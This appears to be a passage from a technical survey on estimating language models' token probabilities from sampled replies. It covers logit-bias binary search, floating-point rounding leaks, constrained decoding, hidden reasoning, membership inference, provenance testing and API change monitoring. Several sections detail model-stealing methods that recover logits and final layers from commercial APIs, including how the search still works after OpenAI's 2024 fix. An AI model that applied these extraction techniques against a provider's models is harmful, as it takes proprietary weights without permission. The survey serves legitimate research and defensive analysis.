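The number of bits needed depends on the range and the precision. If a logit can be anywhere in a range of length B, finding it to within ε takes log₂(B/ε) bits. If the logits are independent and evenly spread over the range, finding all l of them takes l times as many. Dividing by the information in one reply gives the minimum number of queries:

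l log₂(B/ε) / log₂ l

If the customer can bias only N tokens at a time, Carlini and colleagues replace log₂ l with log₂ N. For N = 300, each reply provides at most about 8.2 bits, which doubles the minimum number of queries. With B = 100, estimating each logit to 18 bits of precision then takes at least 24.6/8.2, or about 3.0, queries. Their best method used 3.7, so under these assumptions, choosing the biases better could reduce the number of queries by less than a fifth.

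Simple halving is much further from the minimum because each reply gives only one bit. The reported precision of 7.2 bits is slightly puzzling, since ten halvings of a range of 100 should leave a range of about 0.1. The test probably started from a narrower range or counted precision differently. A starting range of 25 would lower each minimum in the table by only about 0.2, so the comparison would hardly change.

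Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real logits aren't evenly spread, and that better attacks could exploit this. Real logits aren't independent either. An attacker who has recovered the model's final layer can measure as many logits as the model's width and calculate the rest. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 2,048, this means measuring 2,048 logits for each new prefix instead of 100,000, a reduction by a factor of almost 50.

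### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) confirms that the change was in place by March 2024. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user dates the change to 3 March and notes that the bias still influenced the generated text. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates it to about 4 March 2024 and links it to the research on model stealing. Carlini and colleagues don't say how Google changed its interface.

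Since OpenAI's change in March 2024, logit bias no longer affects the returned list of top log-probabilities. This blocked the top-5 method, which relied on a bias to move chosen tokens into the list. It also affected a method that Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) used in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* to test whether models had trained on particular texts. They used a halving search to find the smallest increase in a token's bias that changed the list. A customer would now have to watch for changes in the generated token instead.

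The change also blocked an attack that uses only the leader's log-probability and a bias of −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 removes 63 per cent of that token's probability before rescaling, which makes the leader slightly more likely. The size of the increase reveals the other token's original probability. For a token with a probability of 1.39 per cent, the leader's log-probability rises by 0.0088. For "Polit" it would rise by only 0.00000007, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues obtained just 6.1 bits of precision this way, but they needed only one query per logit.

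The binary search still worked after logit bias was separated from log-probabilities, because it depends only on which token the model returns. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes the search as usable on OpenAI's interface. The customer gets the top token's log-probability from an ordinary query, then searches for the smallest bias that makes another token the top choice. Subtracting that bias from the top token's log-probability gives the other token's log-probability. The change therefore increased the number of queries needed to recover the complete logit vector but did not prevent its recovery.

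OpenAI still documents logit bias on its help pages, but it is unclear whether GPT-6 accepts the setting. Customers can check by giving an unlikely token a bias of 100. If the token doesn't appear, as happens on Anthropic's compatibility layer, the logit-bias search won't work.

### How rounding exposes the common level

In exact arithmetic, neither log-probabilities nor logit biases can reveal a constant added to every logit. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that biases can reveal it when a computer rounds the sum of a logit and its bias.

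The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Larger numbers leave fewer of those digits for the fraction, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. The spacing is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and about 0.0000038 just above it. The same tiny addition can therefore change a number just below 32 but be lost to rounding when added to a number just above it.

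Chen and Gong give an example with the logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). Both pairs have a gap of 2, so they produce the same probabilities. In each pair, the customer adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.00000143 to the second's.

| Original logits | First token after rounding | Second token after rounding | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 28 | 32 | 32 | First token, if it wins ties |
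| 29.875 and 27.875 | 31.875 | About 31.8750019 | Second token |

In the first case the extra 0.00000143 disappears, and in the second it rounds up. The reply can therefore be used to distinguish two sets of logits that give exactly the same probabilities.

The full method takes at most 52 queries. Two identify the leader and the runner-up. Up to 23 measure the gap between them, and three show which token wins a tie. Three more locate the leader's logit within a rounding pattern that repeats every four steps, and up to 21 find its exact value. After the first two queries, no deterministic method that gets one of two possible replies per query can guarantee an answer in fewer than 46 more.

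This limit holds only if the logits are identical on every run, decoding is greedy, and the tie-breaking rule does not change. The software must round each bias and each sum separately in the 32-bit format. The customer must also know a range that contains the leader's logit and have enough bias to move both logits past the next power of two.

Chen and Gong tested 11 open models from seven families on 64 prompts each. The method used one range per model, chosen in advance, and recovered both logits exactly in all 504 cases that met the range assumption. In the other 200, it gave 103 wrong answers and left 97 unresolved. A broader search on stored logits recovered 632 of the 704 cases and accepted no wrong answers.

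They also tested the method on vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang, a similar open program, on computers they controlled. With two possible ranges and some retries, it succeeded on all 128 prompts for a small Qwen model on each program, averaging about 118 queries per prompt. The search can take many more queries when the customer knows less about the likely range. Trying 34 ranges on one GPT-Neo model took an average of 2,428 queries.

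The search takes fewer queries when the logits are coarser. Many models calculate logits in BF16, a format with only eight significant binary digits, before the software adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic. A customer who knows this can restrict the search to numbers that BF16 can represent. For such models, Chen and Gong needed 11 to 15 queries after selecting the two tokens.

Outsiders can sometimes identify the logits' number format if the interface returns log-probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a single number that can be added to all 20 log-probabilities to give values the format can represent. They find that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16 logits, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use the 32-bit format. Rounding can therefore also reveal something about the logits' common level when scores are returned.

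On a busy server, the common level may not have a single value to recover. Chen and Gong ran two small models and varied how many requests were processed together. The greedy replies stayed the same, but the last few binary digits of the logits changed. The exact logits they recovered differed between the two settings for 15 of 16 prompts. They did not test a commercial service, so it's unknown how many providers' systems meet their assumptions.

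One proposal is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Two sets of logits that differ only by a constant then become identical. In 38,968 comparisons of such sets, the replies differed 2,578 times without this step and never with it. Subtracting the largest logit after adding the bias removed none of these differences, because the rounding had already happened.

The fix has little effect on ordinary use. It changed no greedy choices in a test with 9,216 random biases, but it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when the biases left two tokens almost exactly tied. It doesn't prevent the ordinary halving search, because the gaps between logits remain. Leaking the logits' common level matters mainly to someone trying to reconstruct the final layer.

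### Choosing from a fixed list of answers

An interface without logit bias may still let customers restrict the reply to a list of permitted answers. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes the usual method, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. When each answer is a single token, this preserves the ratios between the permitted tokens' probabilities. If the list contains only "sun" and "star", their probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119, and the difference between their log-probabilities is still 2.

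When a customer restricts replies to a list of permitted tokens and uses greedy decoding, the reply shows only which of those tokens has the highest logit. The customer can rank the tokens this way but can't measure the gaps between their logits, because a list can't favour one permitted token over another by a chosen amount. With logit bias, the customer can do both. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives every candidate answer a bias of 100 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has the same effect as a permitted list. Giving the candidates different biases would have shifted the logit gap at which the reply switches from one candidate to another.

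With random draws, a customer can use a permitted list to measure the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities. The list saves the most draws when both tokens are rare. Suppose their probabilities are 2 and 1 in 10 million. If the list contains only these two, the customer can measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 using about 450 draws. Without the list, the same precision would take about 1.5 billion draws, because nearly all of them would return other tokens.

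Comparing a rare token directly with the leader still takes many draws, but the customer could go through intermediate tokens. For a gap of 16, six evenly spaced tokens would create seven steps of about 2.3. Measuring each step from a list of two tokens and adding the results would take about 58,000 draws in total for a standard error of 0.1. This matches the best result with two tokens and a freely chosen temperature, but works at a fixed temperature of 1. The total is a calculation that excludes the work of finding suitable intermediate tokens, and no published experiment appears to have measured gaps this way.

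The method works only if the software enforces the list by removing tokens. If the customer writes the list into the prompt instead, this changes the prefix and therefore the probabilities.

When permitted answers are longer than one token, the ratio of their frequencies can be misleading. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that rescaling the permitted tokens' probabilities at every step changes the relative probabilities of whole answers. Suppose two permitted answers begin with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The required next token has a probability of 0.01 in the first answer and 0.9 in the second, so the second answer is 90 times as likely before rescaling. But if only one token is permitted after each first token, rescaling raises both of these probabilities to 1, and each answer appears in half of the replies.

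## What changes after the first token, and in models that reason before answering?

Each reply to a repeated request gives the customer one draw of the first token. Later tokens are harder to measure because the replies diverge. In the three-token example, about 90 of 1,000 replies begin with "star", and only those 90 show what the model writes after "star". The expected share of replies that begin with a given prefix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it.

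### Waiting for a prefix

Suppose a customer wants to know what follows ten particular tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. All ten appear in about one completion in 1,024 (2¹⁰), so collecting 1,000 useful draws of the eleventh token takes about a million completions, or 11 million generated tokens. If the customer can supply the ten tokens as the start of the reply, 1,000 requests for a single token are enough.

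The number of completions needed depends on both the number of tokens and how predictable they are. If each of the ten had a probability of 0.99, 90 per cent of completions would contain them all, and about 1,100 completions would be enough. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) considers how many samples it takes to produce a given passage at least once. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.5, it takes about 3,070 completions to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

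Log-probabilities don't remove this problem. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that an interface returns them only for the sequence the model chose. A customer who can't supply the ten tokens still has to keep sampling until the model writes them, but the model has to write them only once.

| What the interface returns | Customer supplies the ten tokens | Model has to write them |
|---|---|---|
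| Draws only | 1,000 requests | About 1 million completions |
| Log-probabilities | 1 request | About 1,000 completions on average |

In this example, withholding scores and refusing a supplied prefix each multiply the number of requests by about 1,000.

Controlling the prefix also makes it practical to estimate the probability of a long passage. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Estimating that with a relative standard error of 10 per cent by counting whole completions would take about 10¹⁷ completions. A customer who supplies the correct text up to each token can instead estimate the 50 probabilities separately and multiply them. Because the squared relative errors add up, 5,000 draws at each position, or 250,000 in total, give the same precision.

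Niu and colleagues measure texts one word at a time, giving the model the original text up to each word and counting only the first word of each response. They point out that in a single long continuation, later words depend on what the model has already written instead of on the original text.

### Supplying a prefix to a chat model

In a chat interface, the provider's software puts each message into a template that marks who is speaking, and the model starts writing after the marker that opens its own turn. If the customer types "The brightest object in the daytime sky is the", the model begins a reply to that message. The first token may well be "The" or "That", even if "sun" is by far the most likely continuation of the sentence.

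Prefilling avoids this by placing the customer's text after the marker, but several of the newest models don't accept it. An enforced output format could be a partial substitute. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) restricts models' survey answers to a field named "answer_option" followed by one of the permitted answers. The customer has therefore fixed part of the prefix, because the field name comes before the answer in every reply. The customer can only fix text that fits the format.

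The customer can also ask the model to continue a text, as Niu and colleagues do with a next-word prompt on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. However, the instruction becomes part of the prefix and changes the distribution. If a word has a probability of 0.30 as a plain continuation and 0.45 after the instruction, more draws bring the estimate closer to 0.45. That may be good enough for comparing texts under the same instruction, as they do. Their results on commercial models show how well the method detects training text, but not how far the prompt moves the probabilities.

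Even a customer who wants only the model's answer to a question may not find it in the first token, because the model may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is". Ahnert and colleagues fixed that phrase as the start of the reply and read the token probabilities after it. This was one of eight methods they compared on ten open models and four political surveys, with 32 million simulated responses. Compared with reading the first token directly, fixing the phrase matched human respondents significantly better on one survey, significantly worse on another, and not significantly differently on the other two.

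In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the answers after the fixed phrase agreed poorly across different orders and labellings of the answer options, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Answers in the enforced format scored 0.74. A precise estimate at one position can therefore be a poor guide to the model's answer when the question is laid out differently.

### Where one token ends

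The customer sees characters rather than tokens, so a first token can look the same as a complete answer. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, and "2" has a probability of 0.30 as the first token. If the reply then ends 40 per cent of the time and continues with a final "0" 50 per cent of the time, the answer "2" has a probability of 0.12 and "20" has 0.15. Someone who requested only one token would see "2" in 30 per cent of replies and might mistake that for the probability of the answer "2".

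*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) avoids this error when it reads log-probabilities. It counts a single digit as the answer only if the next token ends the reply, and multiplies the probabilities of successive digits to get the probability of a longer number. It also sets aside cases where the valid answers among the five listed tokens have a combined probability below 0.90.

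Counting complete answers is simpler here than using log-probabilities, because it groups every wording of the same answer and doesn't depend on a short list of top tokens. With log-probabilities, the researcher has to find the relevant tokens and add up their probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues do this for fragments such as "donald" and "Tru", which both refer to the same candidate. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of protecting exercises against AI cheating, warns that some relevant tokens may be missing from the returned list.

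The same property is a drawback for anyone who wants a particular token's logit, because a word's frequency doesn't show how the model divided it into tokens. Niu and colleagues count words because they assume that the target model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is unavailable. An unknown tokenizer can also cause problems when the customer supplies a prefix. Many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the following word, so if the customer's text ends with a space, the usual token for " sun" no longer fits, and the model has to choose among less natural continuations.

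### Averaging over hidden reasoning

A model that reasons first writes a reasoning text r, then an answer y to the request x. If the customer can't see or fix r, each reply may come from a different prefix. The share of replies that give a particular answer then estimates

P(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) p(y|x, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the overall probability of an answer is its probability after each possible reasoning text, averaged according to how likely the model is to write that text. Suppose a model always answers "sun" or "moon" and has only two possible reasoning texts. To get the overall probability of "sun", multiply its probability after each text by the probability that the model writes that text, then add the two results.

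| Reasoning text | Probability of the text | Probability of "sun" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.723 |

"Sun" appears in 72.3 per cent of replies, although the model never computes a next-token distribution in which "sun" has a probability of 0.723. The replies would have the same statistics if "sun" had a probability of 0.723 after every reasoning text, or if it were certain after 72.3 per cent of the texts and impossible after the rest. Collecting more answers wouldn't help the customer distinguish these cases.

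If the provider allows it, the customer can switch reasoning off and get a single distribution again. That distribution gives the probability that the model assigns to the answer without reasoning, which *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the source of the formula above, distinguishes from the average over reasoning texts.

Even someone with full access to the model couldn't compute the average directly, because there are too many possible reasoning texts to add up. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) therefore estimates it by fixing the question and the reasoning so far, sampling 16 continuations, and counting the final answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a sequence of such answer distributions, one for each step of the reasoning. A customer who can't see the reasoning can estimate only the distribution at the start, before the model has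 written any reasoning.

### What scores would add after reasoning

If the interface hid the reasoning but returned the answer token's probability, the customer in the example would read 0.99 in 70 per cent of replies and 0.10 in the other 30 per cent. *Fighting Fire with Fire* states that the average of such readings has the same expected value as the answer's frequency if the interface samples from the distribution it reports. That condition fails if, for instance, the interface rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1.

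Averaging the returned probabilities instead of counting answers would reduce the number of replies needed for a standard error of 0.01 only from about 2,000 to 1,660. A single answer, counted as 1 for "sun" and 0 for "moon", has a variance of 0.200. The returned probability still has a variance of 0.166 because it depends on which reasoning text the model happened to write. For a model without hidden reasoning, one returned probability would replace all 2,000 replies.

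Scores can still help a great deal with rare answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.001 after every reasoning text, one score gives that probability, whereas counting takes about 100,000 replies for a 10 per cent relative standard error. But if one reasoning text in 1,000 makes the answer certain and the others rule it out, the customer needs about 100,000 replies with or without scores.

### Confidence survives, logits do not

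Many customers want to know how consistently a model gives an answer, so they need the average over reasoning texts. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that a single reasoning text doesn't show how much support an answer has across all the others. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses "tunnel vision" to describe the overconfidence that results when a model's answer distribution narrows after it has written one line of reasoning, and says that sampling more reasoning texts corrects for this. In the example, a customer who saw only the 0.99 after text A would miss the 30 per cent of replies in which the reasoning points to "moon".

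Repeated sampling also matters when a model acts as a judge. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a single yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability, which loses most of the information needed to rank cases. With 100 verdicts per case, the estimated probability has a standard error of at most 0.05.

A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight out of ten samples, so the wrong answer gets a score of 0.8. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which is about whether the answer it reached is correct. Answer frequency is closer to the first kind because it describes the question rather than any one reply.

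Customers can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes only one more request. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this stated confidence with log-probabilities on four models answering without reasoning. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher log-probability 62 to 80 per cent of the time and the higher stated confidence 51 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and test.

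The conversions in earlier sections don't reliably recover logits here, because they assume that every draw comes from the same distribution. Suppose the customer could raise the temperature to 2 for the answer alone. The probability of "sun" would fall from 0.99 to 0.909 after text A and rise from 0.10 to 0.25 after text B, for an average of 0.711. Converting that average back to temperature 1 with the usual formula gives 0.858 instead of the correct 0.723. A real temperature setting would probably also change the reasoning, adding further error.

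Hidden reasoning also undermines the attack that Carlini and colleagues used to find a model's width. The logarithm of an average of many distributions generally lies outside the low-dimensional space that contains the model's logit vectors, so the pattern that reveals the width may disappear. Drawing more samples would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

### How closely do counts match returned scores?

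When models choose from fixed answer options without reasoning first, sampled answer frequencies agree closely with first-token probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer World Values Survey questions as members of 2,420 demographic groups. It compared the first-token probabilities of the option letters with the answer frequencies in 100 completions per prompt, sampled at temperature 1. The mean similarity was 0.980 and the median 0.996, on a scale based on Jensen–Shannon divergence where 1 means identical. The model with the lowest agreement averaged 0.960.

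Some of that small difference must be sampling error. If the scale is one minus the divergence in bits, 100 draws from four fairly likely options would lower the similarity by about 0.005 on average even if the two distributions were identical. The median question therefore shows no clear disagreement, but some questions must differ more because the mean is lower. The study's conclusion covers only questions with fixed options.

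Far fewer draws can be enough to rank probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gave the open model OLMo-7B 16-token prefixes and drew up to 16 continuations from each. The ranking of the estimated probabilities correlated highly with the ranking of the true ones. Absolute values need more care. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses log-probabilities for some models and 10 samples for the others. With 10 samples, the standard error can be as high as 0.16, so a small difference between two models on a single answer may come from the estimation method.

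The evidence for reasoning models is less direct. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open models on scientific and mathematical questions. After reasoning, gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one answer label, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely. In a separate experiment with long answers, the researchers generated 10 replies per prompt and measured how often the conclusions agreed. Of the four confidence measures tested, only this agreement was well calibrated, meaning it matched how often the answers were correct.

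*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that the score distributions of model judges also often become narrower after step-by-step reasoning. Even if a model puts almost all its probability on one answer at the end of each reasoning text, that answer can differ between replies.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two measures. It ranks reasoning texts by the model's confidence, which it normally calculates from the least likely tokens in each text. Rankings based on agreement between final answers correlated at 0.80 with the original rankings, while those based on the average log-probability of the whole text correlated at 0.983. Agreement therefore captures much of the same information, but the paper compares it with confidence in the reasoning, not with the probability of the answer token.

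The agreement of 0.980 may not hold for reasoning models. Müller and colleagues compare label probabilities and answer agreement separately with accuracy, which doesn't show how closely the two measures match on the same question. A direct test would generate thousands of replies to each question and compare each answer's frequency with its average returned probability. Researchers could run this test on an open model such as Qwen3, but outsiders can't run it on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return the probabilities.

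## What have sampled probabilities been used for?

Researchers have used sampled probabilities to grade texts, trace models to their origin, look for training data and watch commercial interfaces for unannounced changes. The accuracy these uses require rises roughly in that order. About 20 samples can be enough to grade a text, while detecting a small change in a model by plain counting can take more than 10,000.

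### Grading texts with a model as judge

Researchers often ask one language model to grade another's output on a numerical scale. The judge's reply contains one number, but its next-token distribution usually covers several. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the whole distribution. GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 100 for how well they adhere to human values, and the researchers multiply each number by its probability and add the products. If the judge assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "30" and 40 per cent to "40", the score is 34.

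GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable in 2023, so Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues sampled the model repeatedly for their grading method, *G-Eval*. The average of the sampled grades estimates the same weighted score. In the example with 30 and 40, one draw has a standard deviation of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, so the average of 20 draws has a standard error of 1.1 points. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard error after 20 draws can't exceed 0.45.

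Rare tokens hardly affect the average grade. Missing a grade with a probability of 0.001 changes the average by at most 0.1 points out of 100, although it would make that grade's estimated log-probability negative infinity. Sampling has a small advantage over an interface that lists only 20 tokens, which can leave out some of the 101 possible grades.

The number of draws per text matters only for comparing individual texts. A researcher who wants the average grade of 200 replies can take one draw for each. If every reply had the spread in the example, sampling would add an error of only 0.35 points to the average.

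### Tracing a model to its origin

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes how a developer who has released a model's weights can test whether another company's service runs a modified copy. The test relies on the fact that language models memorize passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and a modified copy inherits this pattern.

The developer takes passages from the training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether passages that came later in training tend to be more probable. The Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well the ranking by training order matches the ranking by probability. If the developer shuffled the data before training and the suspect model is unrelated, the two rankings can agree only by chance.

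The real correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a million passages, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.001. The researchers ran the test with exact log-probabilities on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The p-value (the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the models were unrelated) was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

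In the OLMo-7B experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers imitated a text-only interface by taking three million samples from the model's training data and counting how often the model produced the true next token. The correlations in the table compare the ranking of these estimates with that of the true log-probabilities. The p-values are for the correlations with training order, which are much lower. The last column is a rough calculation, explained below.

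| Draws per prefix | Correlation with the true ranking | p-value of the provenance test | Total draws, relative to exact readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 |

With one draw, every estimate is either 0 or 1. The correlation still reaches 0.71 because likely tokens match more often than unlikely ones, and sorting the prefixes into two groups captures much of the ranking. Even a perfect split into a likelier and a less likely half would reach only 0.87.

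A ranking is enough because the Spearman correlation ignores the size of the differences. If every token's estimate is ten times too low, the order and the result stay the same. The researchers use a slightly different version, which subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same text. This removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts, but it also makes the size of the estimates matter somewhat.

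Sampling noise can't create false accusations, because it is unrelated to the order of the training data, but it does make a real connection harder to detect. If the estimated ranking correlates with the true one at r, the correlation with training order shrinks by about the same factor, and the developer needs about 1/r² times as many prefixes. With one draw per prefix, the developer needs twice as many prefixes as with exact readings. With sixteen draws per prefix, the developer needs only 19 per cent more prefixes, but the total number of draws is 19 times the number of exact readings. A developer with plenty of training data is therefore better off taking one draw from each of many prefixes.

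The p-values don't follow this pattern exactly, since 16 draws gave a weaker result than 4. The difference corresponds to only about half a standard error and could easily be chance. The experiment tested OLMo-7B itself, which continues any text it receives. A fine-tuned copy in a chat interface would need an instruction to continue the passage, and the instruction could disturb the ranking.

The paper estimates that testing a service with eight million sequences of eight tokens each would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. That covers one request per position, so sampling one token at each position would cost the same as requesting one log-probability there.

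### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most methods rely on the fact that models tend to assign higher probability to their training texts than to other texts. Niu and colleagues estimate this probability with the word-by-word sampling described earlier, which gives partial credit for near misses.

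To decide how much credit a near miss earns, they use an embedding model, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The similarity c between two lists is close to 1 for words of similar meaning. Each draw then contributes

exp((c − 1)/τ)

to the count, where τ controls how much credit a near miss gets. An exact match contributes 1. With τ = 0.1, the value for the commercial models, a word with a similarity of 0.6 contributes 0.018 and one with a similarity of 0.1 contributes 0.0001.

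Suppose the real word is "sun" and none of 10 draws produces it, but five produce words with a similarity of 0.6 and five produce words with one of 0.1. The smoothed estimate is 0.0092, and its logarithm is −4.7. Exact counting would give an estimate of zero. Niu and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ before taking the logarithm, which would give −18.4.

The smoothed estimate is better thought of as a measure of how close the sampled words came to the text, because it isn't a true probability. It depends only on the words that appeared in the samples, so in this example it would be the same whether the model gave "sun" a probability of 0.01 or 10⁻⁹.

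A text's likelihood is by itself a weak sign that the text was in the training data, so Niu and colleagues estimate it three times, first for the text alone, then after seven passages from outside the training data, and finally after seven passages from the training data. Outside passages tend to lower the likelihood of a training text more than that of a text the model wasn't trained on. The score is the difference between the second and third average log-probabilities, divided by the first.

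Niu and colleagues report results as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows AUCs for Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. The sampled versions use 100 draws per word. The last row shows ReCaLL, an earlier method that uses exact log-probabilities and passages from outside the training data.

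| Method | Texts of length 32 | Length 64 | Length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 63.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Sampled likelihood | 58.8 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| Sampled, with outside passages | 75.5 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Sampled, with both kinds of passage | 84.8 | 86.5 | 84.7 |
| Exact, with outside passages | 86.1 | 89.8 | 87.4 |

Estimating probabilities by sampling reduces the AUC of the plain likelihood by only 3 to 5 points, but the plain likelihood carried little signal even with exact values. With outside passages, the loss grows to 11 to 13 points. Adding passages from the training data recovers most of that loss, though a method with exact log-probabilities could use them too.

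Partial credit (smoothing) helps only when used with the added passages. Without them, exact counting scored slightly higher than smoothing at every length. With both kinds of passage, smoothing averaged 85.3 and exact counting 79.0. The embedding model also matters, since using Word2Vec, an older one, lowered the results to between 58 and 62.

More draws raise the AUC, but the improvement levels off near 70 draws per word. Over five repeated runs on the same model and benchmark, 10 draws per word gave average AUCs of 68 to 72, depending on the length of the texts. Seventy draws gave 83 to 86, and 100 gave 84 to 88. The method needs far fewer draws than it would take to estimate every word's log-probability accurately, because the errors partly average out over the text.

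For the commercial models, Niu and colleagues sampled 10 times per word and used a newer benchmark, WikiMIA-25, with 120 texts from each group. The second column of results shows how many training texts the method identifies when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

| Model | AUC | Training texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 91.0 | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.2 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 66.3 | 22.1% |

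With so few texts, the AUC has a standard error of about 2 points for GPT-5-Chat and 3.5 points for Claude. Part of the difference between models could come from how well each follows the instruction to return only the next word. The Pythia results suggest that more draws might raise the scores, but nobody has measured this on the commercial models. A simpler earlier method compares raw word counts with and without outside passages. On GPT-5-Chat, it did almost as well, with an AUC of 90.6, and correctly identified slightly more training texts.

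The benchmark has 7,898 word positions. Drawing ten samples at each position for three versions of the text took 236,940 requests, which cost $267 on GPT-5-Chat. If the interface returned the real word's log-probability, a tenth as many requests would be enough.

### Does the benchmark measure membership?

Critics of such tests point out that many benchmarks separate training texts from other texts by date. In WikiMIA, for example, the training texts come from older Wikipedia pages, and the other texts describe events after the model's training data ends. A classifier could therefore score well using only names, dates and topics, without querying the model.

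An older text can also be more predictable to a model that was not trained on it, because other documents in the training data describe the same people and events. A high AUC would then show only that the training data covered the period, while a copyright owner or privacy auditor wants to prove that it included the text itself.

The added passages could make this problem worse. If they come from the same benchmark, one set is older than the other, so the method may be measuring which period a text resembles. Niu and colleagues found that randomly mixing the two sets reduced the AUC from 84.8 to 48.1, and they conclude that the method depends on a meaningful contrast between members and non-members. But mixing the sets also removes any contrast between old and new passages, so the result fits both explanations.

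Niu and colleagues also report that their method beats other text-only methods in most tests on MIMIR, a benchmark that covers computer code, scientific papers and other sources. They take this as evidence that it works beyond WikiMIA-style data. This only partly answers the objection, because a method can beat the others without having a high AUC, and the commercial results come only from WikiMIA-25. A more convincing test would use texts of the same date and type, with a random half included in the training data. The provenance test already has this advantage, since chance decided which passages came late in training.

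An outside auditor also has difficulty choosing the added passages. Swapping one of the seven between the two sets reduced the AUC to 79.8, and swapping three reduced it to 48.7, no better than guessing. Correctly labelled passages of computer code gave only 56.5, because they didn't match the Wikipedia texts. Synthetic passages, which require no knowledge of the training data, gave 75.3.

### Watching an interface for silent changes

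Companies can change a model without telling its users. Some changes are deliberate, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money, and others are mistakes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses, went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

Small changes in a model are very hard to detect by counting sampled tokens. Suppose an update moves the log-probability gap between two equally likely tokens from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, the first token's share rises from 50 to 51.25 per cent. It takes about 12,800 draws before the update and 12,800 after for that difference to be twice its standard error. If log-probabilities were returned and each reading of the gap fluctuated by about 0.05, ten readings before and ten after would give similar confidence. In this example,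 withholding log-probabilities multiplies the number of requests by about 1,300.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured the difference on real models. Their method sends the letter "x" and requests one token with its list of log-probabilities. It averages each token's log-probability over 10 replies from each of two periods and compares the averages. To test whether the gap between the averages could be due to chance, it repeatedly splits the pooled replies at random into two groups and counts how often these groups differ by more than the two periods do.

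Log-probability tracking was compared with two text-only tests on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, removing some of the weights, and adding random noise. One of the text-only tests uses 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

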